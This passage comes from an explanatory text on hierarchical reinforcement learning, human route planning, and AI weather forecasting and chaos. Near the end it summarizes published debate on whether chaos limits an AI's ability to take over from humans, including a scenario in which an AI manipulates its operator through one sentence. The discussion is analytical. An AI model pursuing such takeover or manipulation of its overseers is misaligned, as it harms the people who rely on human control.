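Hafner and colleagues tested Director on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze using a camera on its body. The robot earned a reward only while touching the target. DreamerV2, which has no hierarchy, solved the smallest of four mazes, whereas Director learned to solve all four. In another test, the agent had to step on colored pads in the right order and got no reward until it completed the sequence. Director found the sequence with up to six pads. A non-hierarchical agent with its own exploration bonus did well with three pads but failed completely with six.

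The researchers tested Director on Crafter, a two-dimensional game that *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes as a computationally lightweight version of Minecraft, but not on Minecraft itself. The world model can turn the manager's goals back into images, so people can see them. In Crafter, the manager chose useful subgoals that nobody had identified for it. Its goals showed more wood and a pickaxe in the inventory, then a cave where the worker could find stone. At nightfall, they showed a small cave or island where the agent would be safe from monsters.

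When its worker learned only from goals, Director did worse than DreamerV2 on some standard tasks. Giving the worker part of the task reward as well closed the gap. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, similarly warned that hierarchical solutions often give up a little performance for faster learning. Director's manager can set only a whole state as a goal, and only at fixed intervals, so the worker has to handle anything that depends on finer detail or timing.

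### Why learned options collapse

Director's designers chose its eight-step interval. An agent could instead learn when each multi-step action, or option, should stop. In 2017, Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup proposed a method for this called the option-critic. By trial and error, it simultaneously learns how each option should act, when it should stop, and which option the agent should choose next, using only the task's reward.

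To decide whether option o should stop in state s, the method compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

If A is negative, training makes the option more likely to stop there. But if the agent always chooses the best option, V(s) is the largest of the Q values, so A can never be positive. Training then never makes an option less likely to stop, and makes it more likely to stop wherever another option looks even slightly better. Because the estimates contain errors, some other option nearly always looks better. Over time, every option may end up lasting a single step.

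The same comparison helped the agent that took shortcuts between landmarks, because it already had good options and accurate values. Here the agent is still learning its options, and the rule does nothing to make them last.

Learned options can also collapse into a single option that does the entire task while the agent ignores the rest. This may happen because a large neural network can carry out the whole task by itself. Researchers have tried giving the agent a small penalty c each time it stops an option, so that it switches only when choosing again is better by more than c. If c is too small, the options still shrink to single steps, and if it is too large, the agent never switches. Both kinds of collapse can earn the full reward on the training task. Long, reusable options help mainly on later tasks, which the training reward does not include.

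### Multi-step actions inside a sequence model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) say in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* that the option-critic and similar methods tend to fail in this way. The team instead looked for multi-step actions inside a network that had learned only to predict what other agents would do next.

Their tasks require an agent to visit colored locations in a certain order while avoiding walls and other colors. One version takes place on a grid and the other uses a simulated four-legged robot. They first trained a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, on recordings of skilled agents. The recordings contained no rewards or labels for the current subgoal. A simple classifier could still identify the subgoal from the network's internal activity, and its accuracy rose as the agent's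 movements gave more evidence of where it was going.

The researchers could also steer the network by replacing e, the list of numbers that represents its activity halfway through, with e + Ue, where U is a table of numbers trained for one subgoal. The network then headed for that subgoal's color. By switching tables in the correct order, the researchers got it to complete longer sequences that were not in the recordings.

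A second network then learned to do the steering without labels. At each step, it proposes a code for a new table and a switching value β between 0 and 1:

code now = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × previous code

When β is 0, the old code remains in use. Training rewards the steering network for predicting the recorded actions but penalizes it for the information in its proposals. Keeping the old code requires no new information, so switching is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions. Although nothing else encouraged long actions, β stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped close to 1 almost exactly when the recorded agent changed its subgoal.

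This worked only when the sequence model stayed fixed. When both networks trained together, the steering network usually switched only once, at the beginning, which is another form of the whole-task collapse. During this training, the steering network could also see the rest of the recording. When the agent had to act by itself, a policy that couldn't see ahead replaced the steering network.

In the final test, the agent received a single reward for completing an entire new sequence. The sequence model alone, choosing one action at a time, succeeded about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning could not improve it. Learning to choose codes instead of actions led to a high success rate in both environments, over 30 training runs in each. None of the alternatives learned the task within a million episodes. One of them, which had to choose a new code at every step, succeeded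 fairly often at the start but did not improve, perhaps because it was hard to attribute the reward to any of its many choices.

The savings resemble those in the Tower of Hanoi. If a task had five subgoals and six possible colors for each, there would be 6⁵ = 7,776 sequences to try, no matter how many steps it took to walk from one subgoal to the next.

Kobayashi and colleagues caution that they tested the method in a controlled setting and have yet to apply it to larger models and tasks. The setting also favored the method because the researchers built the tasks from subgoals, which the skilled agents in the recordings pursued one after another. A person playing Minecraft might gather wood on the way to a cave while running from a monster, which makes it less clear where one subgoal ends and the next begins. The experiment also counted completed sequences but did not measure how direct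 the routes were.

### Is a hierarchy necessary?

Director's success could come from its hierarchy or merely from better exploration. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested the possible benefits of hierarchy separately in walking, navigation and object-moving tasks. Most of the advantage came from exploration. Hierarchy did little to make good behavior easier to learn once the agent had found it, and simpler exploration methods that borrowed ideas from hierarchy performed about as well as the hierarchical agents.

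A random walk shows why keeping to one direction for several steps improves exploration. An agent that steps left or right at random is typically about √n steps from its starting point after n steps. If it keeps each direction for k steps, the distance is about √(kn). After 800 steps, that is about 28 steps for an agent that chooses a direction at every step and 80 for one that chooses every eight steps. The second agent sees much more of the world, although it has no subgoals and no manager.

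Director's own tests partly support this view. Without the manager's exploration bonus, Director failed in the robot maze. Giving the worker a bonus too made things worse, because the robot's legs moved too chaotically. The agent without a hierarchy had the same problem and kept flipping over. So exploration was essential, but the agent had to explore by trying different goals rather than different leg movements. A simpler method might achieve this too, as Nachum and colleagues would expect, but their argument starts from tasks in which the agent can see everything relevant, which it can't do in Minecraft.

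DreamerV3 is the best-known example of success without an explicit hierarchy, but its designers chose twelve subgoals and rewarded the agent for reaching each one. Its success therefore doesn't show that an agent can do without subgoals. None of the Dreamer 4 versions in the table above has a manager, and the one without subgoals almost never made an iron pickaxe. These results suggest that an agent doesn't need a separate planning network if something else, such as a reward, a list or a language model, divides the task into subgoals.

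### How far from the best play

If agents are scored only on whether they find a diamond, one that finds it after 59 minutes and three deaths scores the same as one that walks straight to it. Average times can mislead too. Dreamer 4 took an average of 20.7 minutes to reach a diamond, close to human speed, but this average covers only the seven episodes out of 1,000 in which it succeeded. Each episode lasted an hour, so it played for about 143 hours per diamond. Experienced players, at 20 minutes each, would find more than 400 diamonds in that time.

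The average human player is not optimal either. The fastest speedrunners, who compete to finish the game quickly, kill the dragon in less than ten minutes. Their records overstate what a perfect player could do in a typical world, because speedrunners abandon any attempt that starts badly and set their records in the luckiest of a great many worlds. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same worlds and the same controls.

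Yi and colleagues made such an estimate for the diamond stage. Thirty human operators used the same commands as DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and received the same information about the blocks, displayed as a three-dimensional scene. They found a diamond in 22 of 30 attempts, and the model found one in 11 of 30. With tools that let it see through rock, the model succeeded every time. The best attainable success rate without such tools is therefore probably between 73% and 100%, which puts the model's value loss at 37 to 63 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it rests on one world and a few dozen attempts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did much better in full games, was not tested.

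## People finding their way through mazes and networks

People have very little working memory, yet most can plan a route across an unfamiliar city. Researchers use mazes and small networks to study how people simplify such problems. A computer can find the best route to compare with a person's choice, and researchers can test what people remember to learn which parts of the problem they had in mind.

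### Which obstacles are worth noticing

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) analyzed how 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes. Each maze was an 11-by-11 grid with a cross-shaped wall in the middle and seven other obstacles, all visible. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

The researchers compared these ratings with a cost-benefit model. In the model, a planner forms a simplified picture of the maze that includes only some of the obstacles, finds the best plan in that picture, and then follows it in the real maze. The value of a picture c is

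VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the plan made from the picture, U(π_c) is the value of that plan in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the picture. Each step costs 1, and so does each obstacle that the planner keeps in mind.

Suppose the shortest route takes 10 steps and there are three obstacles. Obstacle A lies straight across the way to the goal. A plan that ignores it pushes the dot against A forever, which costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 with the model's discount factor of 0.99. Obstacle B sticks out at a corner that the dot passes half the time. A plan that ignores B chooses at random there between two moves that look equally good, one of which B blocks, and so wastes one move on average. Ignoring B therefore costs half a step overall. Obstacle C is nowhere near any sensible route. If we leave out the discount on short routes, the scores are:

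| Obstacles in the picture | Value of the plan in the real maze | Cost of the picture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | −10.5 | 1 | −11.5 |
| A and B | −10 | 2 | −12 |
| A and C | −10.5 | 2 | −12.5 |
| A, B and C | −10 | 3 | −13 |

The best mental picture includes only A. B affects the route, but keeping it in mind takes more effort than occasionally bumping into it.

The model predicted which obstacles people said they had noticed. But people may simply notice what they pass, and in this first experiment an obstacle's distance from the person's route mattered even more than the model's prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but lay far from the best route. They also hid the obstacles as soon as the dot moved, so people had to plan in advance. Afterwards, people had to say which of two positions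 an obstacle had been in. The model was the best of the predictors the researchers compared on these mazes, and also when people had to uncover each obstacle with the mouse while planning.

Two control groups saw the same mazes but did not have to plan. One watched for a red dot, and the other followed a trail of crumbs along someone else's route. Their memory of the obstacles did not fully account for the planners' memory of them, so planning itself seems to affect which obstacles people keep in mind.

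### Optimal for the planner and optimal in the maze

These experiments measured what people had in mind but not how close their routes were to the shortest one. A planner can choose the best possible mental picture and still take a longer route than necessary, as the planner that keeps only A in mind does.

The model does limit this loss. Let λ be the cost of keeping one obstacle in mind, N the number of obstacles and m the number in the best picture. The best picture scores at least as well as the complete one, so

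U(best picture) − λm ≥ U(complete picture) − λN,

and the value loss is at most λ(N − m). In other words, the planner never loses more in the maze than it saves in memory. With seven obstacles, λ = 1 and three obstacles in the picture, the loss is at most four steps. On a 12-step route, that could still be a third of the distance.

If λ is large, the limit is useless. Suppose keeping each obstacle in the example in mind lowers the score by 90. The empty picture then scores −100 and the picture with only A scores −100.5, so the best choice is to remember nothing and push against the wall forever. This agent simplifies optimally, given the penalty, but never reaches the goal. For the agent to be near-optimal in the world as well, the penalty must be small enough for it to keep the details that matter in mind. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which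 extends the model to driving, gives the example of overtaking. A driver who thinks only about the car ahead has a simpler picture than one who also considers the car in the passing lane, but may crash.

People seem to adjust their effort to the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people problems that required planning through one to eight subgoals, and found that they tended to plan only as deeply as each problem required. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* reports that people use simpler policies when the environment is less predictable and precise comparisons are less likely to help. Both findings fit a planner that weighs the effort of planning against its benefits, but neither shows that such a planner's choices are near-optimal in the world.

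### Groupings that hide the shorter way

People also simplify by grouping places. In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020), Tomov, Yagati and colleagues propose that people use these groups to plan hierarchically, working out the details within each group only when they get there. With a billion places in nine levels of groups, such a planner would need about 19 units of memory and time to start out in the right direction, compared with about a billion for a planner without groups.

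To save this much, the planner stores only one link between any two groups. It takes a detour when the start and goal are directly joined by a link it has not stored.

Tomov and colleagues tested whether people do this on a virtual subway with ten stops in a ring. Three quarters of the practice trips went from stop 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 or from 10 to 7, which encouraged people to think of the ring as three groups. They then had to travel from stop 6 to stop 1, which takes five moves in either direction. Of 87 people, 58 set off toward stop 5, the direction that crosses one group boundary instead of two.

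This preference did not make people's routes longer, because both options were equally long. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, a 2014 study by Solway and colleagues, had found a similar preference in the Tower of Hanoi, where some pairs of positions have two shortest solutions. People tended to choose the one that crossed fewer boundaries between groups of positions.

In the next experiment, Tomov and colleagues removed stop 10, which made the route through stop 7 one move shorter than the other. After the same kind of practice, 53 of 78 people still set off the longer way. If all 78 had continued in the direction they chose, their trips would have averaged 17% longer than the shortest route. But people whose practice trips were random did no better than chance, so some of the extra length probably came from not knowing the network well.

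A version with the whole map on the screen removed that problem. Of the people given misleading practice, 52 of 119 (44%) chose the longer way, compared with 43 of 178 (24%) after random practice. With the map, fewer people in both groups chose the longer way, but misleading practice still raised the share by about 20 percentage points. Results after practice designed to suggest a helpful grouping did not differ significantly from those after random practice, with or without the map.

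Like the tests of the poker programs, the test was designed to expose a weakness that might rarely appear in ordinary use. The grouping did no harm on the practice trips that had encouraged it, because each of those trips began and ended in the same group. Grouping can also follow the structure of the world rather than conceal it. In *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025), people looking for a hidden exit searched modular mazes one unit at a time.

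People can also miss a shortcut because they already know another way. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, had people learn routes in a grid, then opened a shortcut to an object they had passed but never had to fetch. The shortcut took 55 steps, and the best route that reused a familiar path took 61. People reused part of a familiar path about 63% of the time. In a similar experiment without the shortcut, people made their first move sooner when they reused an old path than when they took a new one. Walking six extra steps, 11% more than the shortest route, may therefore have been a reasonable way to reduce planning.

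### Where people put their subgoals

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, applied the cost-benefit approach to subgoals. In their model, the value of heading from place s to subgoal z is

R(s, z) = −(expected length of the route + expected search time).

The planner picks the sequence of subgoals with the highest total value. The best set of subgoals gives the highest average value over all the trips the person may have to make.

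The best subgoals depend on how the planner searches. Iterative deepening, for example, looks for a one-step route, then a two-step route, and so on. A subgoal halfway along saves it a lot of work, for the same reason that dividing a solution into pieces does in the Tower of Hanoi. A planner that wanders at random can do worse with a subgoal, because it might otherwise reach the goal without passing through the subgoal.

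The researchers tested the model with 806 people on 30 networks, each with eight places. They chose the networks at random from a pool of 1,676, whereas earlier studies had used a few hand-picked ones with obvious bottlenecks. The places appeared in random order around a circle, so their positions on the screen didn't show how far apart they were in the network. During a trip, people saw only the links from their current location. After 30 longer trips and some short ones, they answered questions about where they would stop along the way, what they would set as a subgoal and where they would like to be able to teleport.

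The table shows how much better each account predicted people's choice of subgoals than random guessing did. A higher number means a better fit:

| What determines the choice of subgoal | Fit |
|---|---|
| How many shortest routes pass through the place | 5,598 |
| Route length and search time, with iterative deepening | 5,183 |
| Route length and search time, with breadth-first search | 4,413 |
| The most compact description of the best routes (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 |
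| Groups inferred from the links (Tomov and colleagues) | 3,679 |
| How often the person had visited the place | 3,223 |

The first account, betweenness centrality, is a rule of thumb that favors subgoals lying along many trips. For example, in a row of five stops, the middle one lies between the ends of four of the ten possible trips, and each of its neighbors lies between the ends of three. Across many networks, this rule gives much the same subgoals as the model with iterative deepening. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use it because it takes less computation than working out how much search each subgoal would require.

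This experiment also provides a measure of value loss. In the first half of the longer trips, people took 36% more moves than necessary on average, and in the second half 20% more. By then, 79% of their routes were as short as possible, which implies that the rest averaged nearly twice as many moves as necessary. The researchers excluded 15% of people from these figures, mostly because their routes were too inefficient, so the average for everyone would be worse.

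People who chose subgoals more often also took shorter routes, but the correlation was modest (−0.29), and the instructions had suggested using subgoals. The evidence about which subgoals people used comes mainly from their own reports. When there were several shortest routes, the subgoal a person named was on the route they had taken in 75% of cases, compared with 71% expected by chance.

### The cost of choosing what to ignore

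Both cost-benefit models leave out the work of choosing the simplification. To score a simplified picture of a maze, a planner has to know how well the resulting plan would work in the full maze. Ho and colleagues calculated their predictions by planning with all 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of obstacles, which would take a person much more work than planning once with all seven. Simplifying the choice of picture wouldn't help, because the person would then have to choose that simplification too, and so on without end. Correa and colleagues acknowledge that a brute-force search for the best subgoals also takes more computation than solving the task. Finding the best options for a gridworld has the same problem.

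Ho and colleagues reply that their model describes which pictures people end up with, not how people find them. This makes the model consistent with the objection but leaves the problem unsolved.

Tomov and colleagues assume that people build their groupings gradually, through years of experience, and then use them to plan within seconds. This spreads the computation needed to build the groupings over many trips. The assumption can explain how someone plans a route through their hometown, but it is less helpful for explaining how people planned in Ho's experiments, where they had never seen the mazes before.

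Rules of thumb can also reduce the work. Calculating betweenness centrality still requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, although a planner can estimate it from a sample. Attending to one area of the maze at a time takes even less computation. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reanalyzes Ho's data and adds a new experiment. People who noticed one obstacle also tended to notice its neighbors, even irrelevant ones. Their mental pictures of the maze were closer to the model's when the important obstacles were mostly on one side of the screen. So people keep in mind some details that the best picture would leave out, but they don't have to evaluate each obstacle separately.

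*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) avoids the regress by having the planner build its picture of the maze while it plans. The model starts with almost no obstacles in its picture and imagines following a route. Before each imagined step, it checks the real maze for an obstacle in the next cell. If it finds one, it adds the obstacle to the picture and plans again from there. It may later forget obstacles it hasn't used for a while.

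In the three-obstacle example, this planner would first plan a straight path to the goal, find that A blocks it, and plan a way around A. It would add B only if the new route ran into it, and would never consider C. This takes two or three plans instead of one for each of the eight possible pictures.

The just-in-time model also fits Ho's data better. In the two experiments where people uncovered obstacles with the mouse, its predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the cost-benefit model. For memory, the correlations were very close (0.95 and 0.93) because the two models usually make similar predictions.

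Chen and colleagues therefore designed a task for which the models make different predictions. People saw a ball above an array of bumpers and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. The ball was sure to hit some bumpers that didn't affect which bucket it reached, and had only an even chance of hitting others that affected this greatly. A planner with the best possible picture would remember the bumpers that affected the outcome and ignore those that didn't, but people did the opposite. The just-in-time model's predictions correlated with people's memory at 0.84, and the cost-benefit model's at −0.65.

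This weakens the claim that people simplify optimally. They seem to remember the obstacles they come across while imagining their route, and in most mazes those are also the ones that matter. But the result helps the reply from abstraction, because a planner can apparently find a good simplified picture of the maze without first searching for the best one. In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time method gave the best balance of route length, search and memory under most weightings of the three. Planning with every obstacle was better when search was weighted heavily and memory lightly.

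But the method relies on relevant details being visible and close to the imagined route. Someone planning an evening walk may check every street for obstacles but never think about when the last bus home leaves.

### People and neural networks on the same routes

Carvalho and colleagues also tested neural networks and search algorithms on their grid tasks. A standard network trained to reach many goals never reached the new object in the shortcut experiment, and two methods designed to transfer learning between goals succeeded less than 8% of the time. These networks had learned only about places along the routes they had practiced.

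The researchers' own method, Multitask Preplay, helps a network learn more from practice. While replaying a trip to one goal, the network also simulates going on to other goals nearby and stores what it learns. It reached the new object 98% of the time and reused a familiar path in 99.5% of cases. Breadth-first search, which always finds the shortest route, never reused one, and depth-first search did so 39% of the time. People reused one 63% of the time, less often than the network but more often than either search method, so some of them may have planned afresh.

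People's reaction times support the idea that they had worked out part of the answer in advance. They made their first move slightly sooner on a 56-step route from a place they had passed during practice than on a 44-step route from an unfamiliar one. If they had planned both routes from scratch, they should have started the shorter one sooner.

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can solve mazes without simplifying them much. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found the shortest path in 96% of a set of maze images and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79%. The models turned each image into a grid of text and then tried paths step by step, using thousands of tokens. When a path was too long to work out within the token limit, they gave up. A person, according to the paper, can trace a path through a 20-by-20 maze by eye in seconds.

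## Weather: when small discarded details grow

In the atmosphere, an error about one cloud can grow until it changes the path of storms on another continent. Nobody can measure every gust of wind, so every forecast leaves out details that will eventually matter. By contrast, a person who leaves an obstacle out of a mental map of a maze may bump into it, but the obstacle doesn't grow. In Simon's nearly decomposable building, small differences even faded with time.

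### What extra precision gains

A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if two nearly identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. After t days, an initial error e has grown to

e × 2^(t/2).

If forecasters cut the initial error by a factor of 1,000, it must double about ten times to return to its old size, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten doublings take about 20 days, so the forecast stays useful for about that much longer. Each further 20 days would require another factor of 1,000, so 60 extra days would require cutting the initial error by a factor of a billion.

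Heninger (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, made a similar calculation for pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, enough to turn an atom-sized error into a disk-sized one. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would let a player predict only about four more bounces.

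By this arithmetic, forecasts could extend arbitrarily far ahead given precise enough measurements, but the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that forecasts of the atmosphere have a fixed limit because smaller errors grow faster. Suppose that halving the initial error adds two days to a forecast, halving it again adds one day, a third halving adds half a day, and so on. However precise the measurements become, the total gain can't exceed 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 days. Many researchers reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger limit.

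In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) explain that tiny errors grow fastest in storm clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the predicted clouds no longer match the real ones. The errors then spread outward and reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. In a physics-based model, Selz and Craig found that the forecast lengthened steadily as they reduced the initial error to a tenth of today's level. Further reductions helped less, and by their measure the forecast never extended beyond 12 or 13 days.

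### What stays predictable

Nobody can forecast today whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2040, but July 2040 will almost certainly be warmer there than January 2040. Errors in forecasting single days largely cancel in an average. If daily temperatures vary independently around the seasonal norm with standard deviation σ, the average of n days has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. With σ = 4 °C, that is 0.7 °C for one month and 0.13 °C for thirty such months. Real temperatures are correlated from one day to the next, so averaging more days reduces the variation more slowly than this.

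*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) points out that slow, predictable changes in ocean, land and ice drive long-term climate trends. A climate model can therefore predict these trends even if it gets the date of every storm wrong, as long as it includes the slow changes and the average effect of storms.

In 2026, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a learned model for forecasts two to six weeks ahead, a range between weather and climate. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that most information about the starting state is lost after about two weeks, so the remaining skill comes largely from slow, large-scale patterns such as a band of tropical storms that travels around the globe. The new model uses a coarser grid than ECMWF's ten-day models and advances in steps of 24 hours instead of six, so errors have fewer steps in which to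 accumulate. It matches the physics-based system from week two to week six. Its forecast for Christmas 2026, made four weeks ahead, was about 1 °C warmer than normal in most of Europe. That is a shift in the odds and can't be used to predict snow on a particular day.

### Forecasting without the equations

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid, and a supercomputer solves the equations for air, heat and moisture in each cell. Approximate formulas stand in for anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud. To build a learned model, researchers instead train a neural network on about 40 years of past weather to predict the next state from the present one:

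state(t + Δt) = network(state(t))

The step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. To forecast later days, the program feeds each prediction back into the network.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, outperformed ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on more than 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Its successor, GenCast, produces an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that shows how likely each outcome is. In 2024, it outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures and took eight minutes to produce a 15-day forecast. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean survey, reports these figures. It also reports that the learned model used by the US weather agency NOAA since December 2025 needs 0.3% of the computing resources of the agency's physics-based model.

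These percentages count wins but don't measure their size. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that the next model in the series beat GenCast on 99.9% of measures, by 6.5% on average. The model in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) then set a new record for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. It issues a new forecast every hour and matches the resolution of global physics-based models. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that a related model can give an extra day of warning for tropical cyclones, which is a small gain in range but may be enough time to evacuate a town.

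Learned weather models need little computation to run, but much of the work behind them happens beforehand. Researchers train them mostly on analyses, which are estimates of the weather that combine a physics-based model's predictions with observations. Most learned models also start each forecast from an analysis. WeatherNext 3 adds satellite images that are only about an hour old, but it still needs the analysis. Physicists and their supercomputers therefore supplied much of the abstraction, which the networks learned to use with little computation.

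### Averages and record-breaking heat

A weather model can be accurate on average and still miss the most dangerous days. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that ECMWF's physics-based model beat GraphCast and two other learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Each model gave a single forecast without probabilities.

The way researchers train a single forecast helps to explain this. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30 °C or 40 °C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 35 °C, which gives no warning of 40. Planning for average demand had the same drawback in the factory example. An ensemble can show both possibilities, and forecasters grade it with the continuous ranked probability score,

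CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where y is what happened, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and lower is better. If the temperature reaches 40 °C, the single forecast of 35 scores 5. A forecast that gives 30 and 40 equal chances scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

The result also depends on how the models are compared. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics-based models usually score better if researchers look only at days when an extreme occurred, because those models predict records more often. Learned models usually score better when false alarms count more heavily than misses. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared learned ensembles with physics-based ones. The learned ensembles were better at forecasting extreme heat in every region and at every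 range tested, and they missed fewer records. *Beyond the record* (2026) found the same for most other variables. Much of the learned models' apparent weakness therefore came from reducing the forecast to one number, rather than from replacing the equations with a network.

### Two weeks or thirty days

The traditional limit of about two weeks comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from a model in which errors doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) by looking for better starting states. They ran GraphCast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

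For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error after ten days. In a smaller set adjusted using 32 days of later weather, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days. Nobody can make such forecasts in real time, because the method requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict.

Because the researchers used later weather to adjust the starting states, they might have matched the forecasts to the known weather without making those states more accurate. One result suggests that the states did improve, since forecasts adjusted using only the first 14 days remained better than ordinary ones until about day 30. But when the researchers started Pangu-Weather, a different learned model, from the adjusted states, its error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the adjustments must therefore have compensated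 for GraphCast's own faults.

Vonich and Hakim conclude that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, so the atmosphere may be more predictable than researchers thought. Selz and Craig's results give reason to doubt this. They changed the starting state by a thousandth of today's typical error, and none of the learned models they tested reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Results from some, including Pangu-Weather, implied no limit on how far ahead forecasts could reach. GraphCast did show a limit of about 15 days, but it came from rounding errors in the computer. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that newer models designed to produce ensembles also reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. Experiments with models that don't reproduce the effect cannot show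 that it is absent from the atmosphere. Leung (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, describes the matter as a continuing controversy.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute both the models' accuracy and their lack of a butterfly effect to the detail missing from their training data. They used a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which represent small disturbances. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of one trained on all the variables at every step. The second network showed something like the butterfly effect. The first learned the average influence of the fast variables without having to predict them, so it avoided their fast-growing errors.

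Pangu-Weather followed the same pattern. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days when it advanced in 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. Shorter steps also give a model more chances to compound its own mistakes, so this test is less clear than the one with the simplified atmosphere, where the researchers could vary the missing variables and the step length separately.

Leaving out small details therefore improves today's forecasts of large weather patterns over the next week or two, but it could cause problems later. Selz and Craig see no sign that it harms ordinary forecasts now, because today's starting errors are about ten times larger than the level at which the butterfly effect takes over. If those errors shrank tenfold, a model without the effect would make forecasters too confident. Hassanzadeh and colleagues expect the most serious problems in learned models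 of long-term climate, whose training data leave out even more detail.

### Does intelligence help a long-range planner?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) use such limits to argue about how powerful AI could become. They argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. A sophisticated model easily beats a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day three months away, both do little better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same to hold for companies and countries, because these involve many people who are hard to predict.

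They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one that AI runs entirely. AI engineers would be very useful, since people can test a bridge design or a program soon after getting it. An AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any, because its ten-year strategy would depend on events that nobody can foresee. This matters for fears that AI could take control from humans, since the opponents of an AI that tried this would have their own powerful AI tools for short-term work.

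As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite test scores of Swedish men. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and doctors about 1.2. But companies choose their leaders for many reasons, and differences of this size among people are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits some predictions even for a mind with unlimited computing power. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which an AI system says one sentence to its operator and sets off a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow. If some processes in human brains are chaotic, as AI Impacts suspects, no amount of intelligence would make such a plan reliable.

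Critics accept that chaos limits prediction but deny that it limits action as much. A reply to *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that Heninger's calculation includes no player, so it cannot show how well anyone could play. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* grants that chaos restricts what a superintelligence could do, but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

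### Acting without a long forecast

An agent can correct its course instead of predicting where it will end up. Suppose any deviation from the plan doubles every day. Each day the agent measures the deviation, with an error of at most ε, and pushes back by the measured amount. At most ε is left, which doubles before the next correction, so the agent never drifts more than 2ε from the plan. Without corrections, a deviation of ε would grow about a millionfold in 20 days.

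This works for steering a ship or balancing a pole, where the agent gets feedback quickly and can undo its mistakes. An agent that can act only every ten days has to tolerate a drift of 1,024ε. Correction doesn't help with decisions the agent can't reverse, such as where to build a dam, or with a storm, which nobody can move back onto its predicted path.

For decisions of that kind, an agent can look for a plan that works in many possible futures. A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that a well-designed AI adviser would offer plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Take a farmer who has to plant before knowing whether the year will be wet or dry, with equal chances of each. The numbers are profits:

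| Plan | Wet year | Dry year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Chickpeas | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Sorghum | 7 | 7 | 7 |
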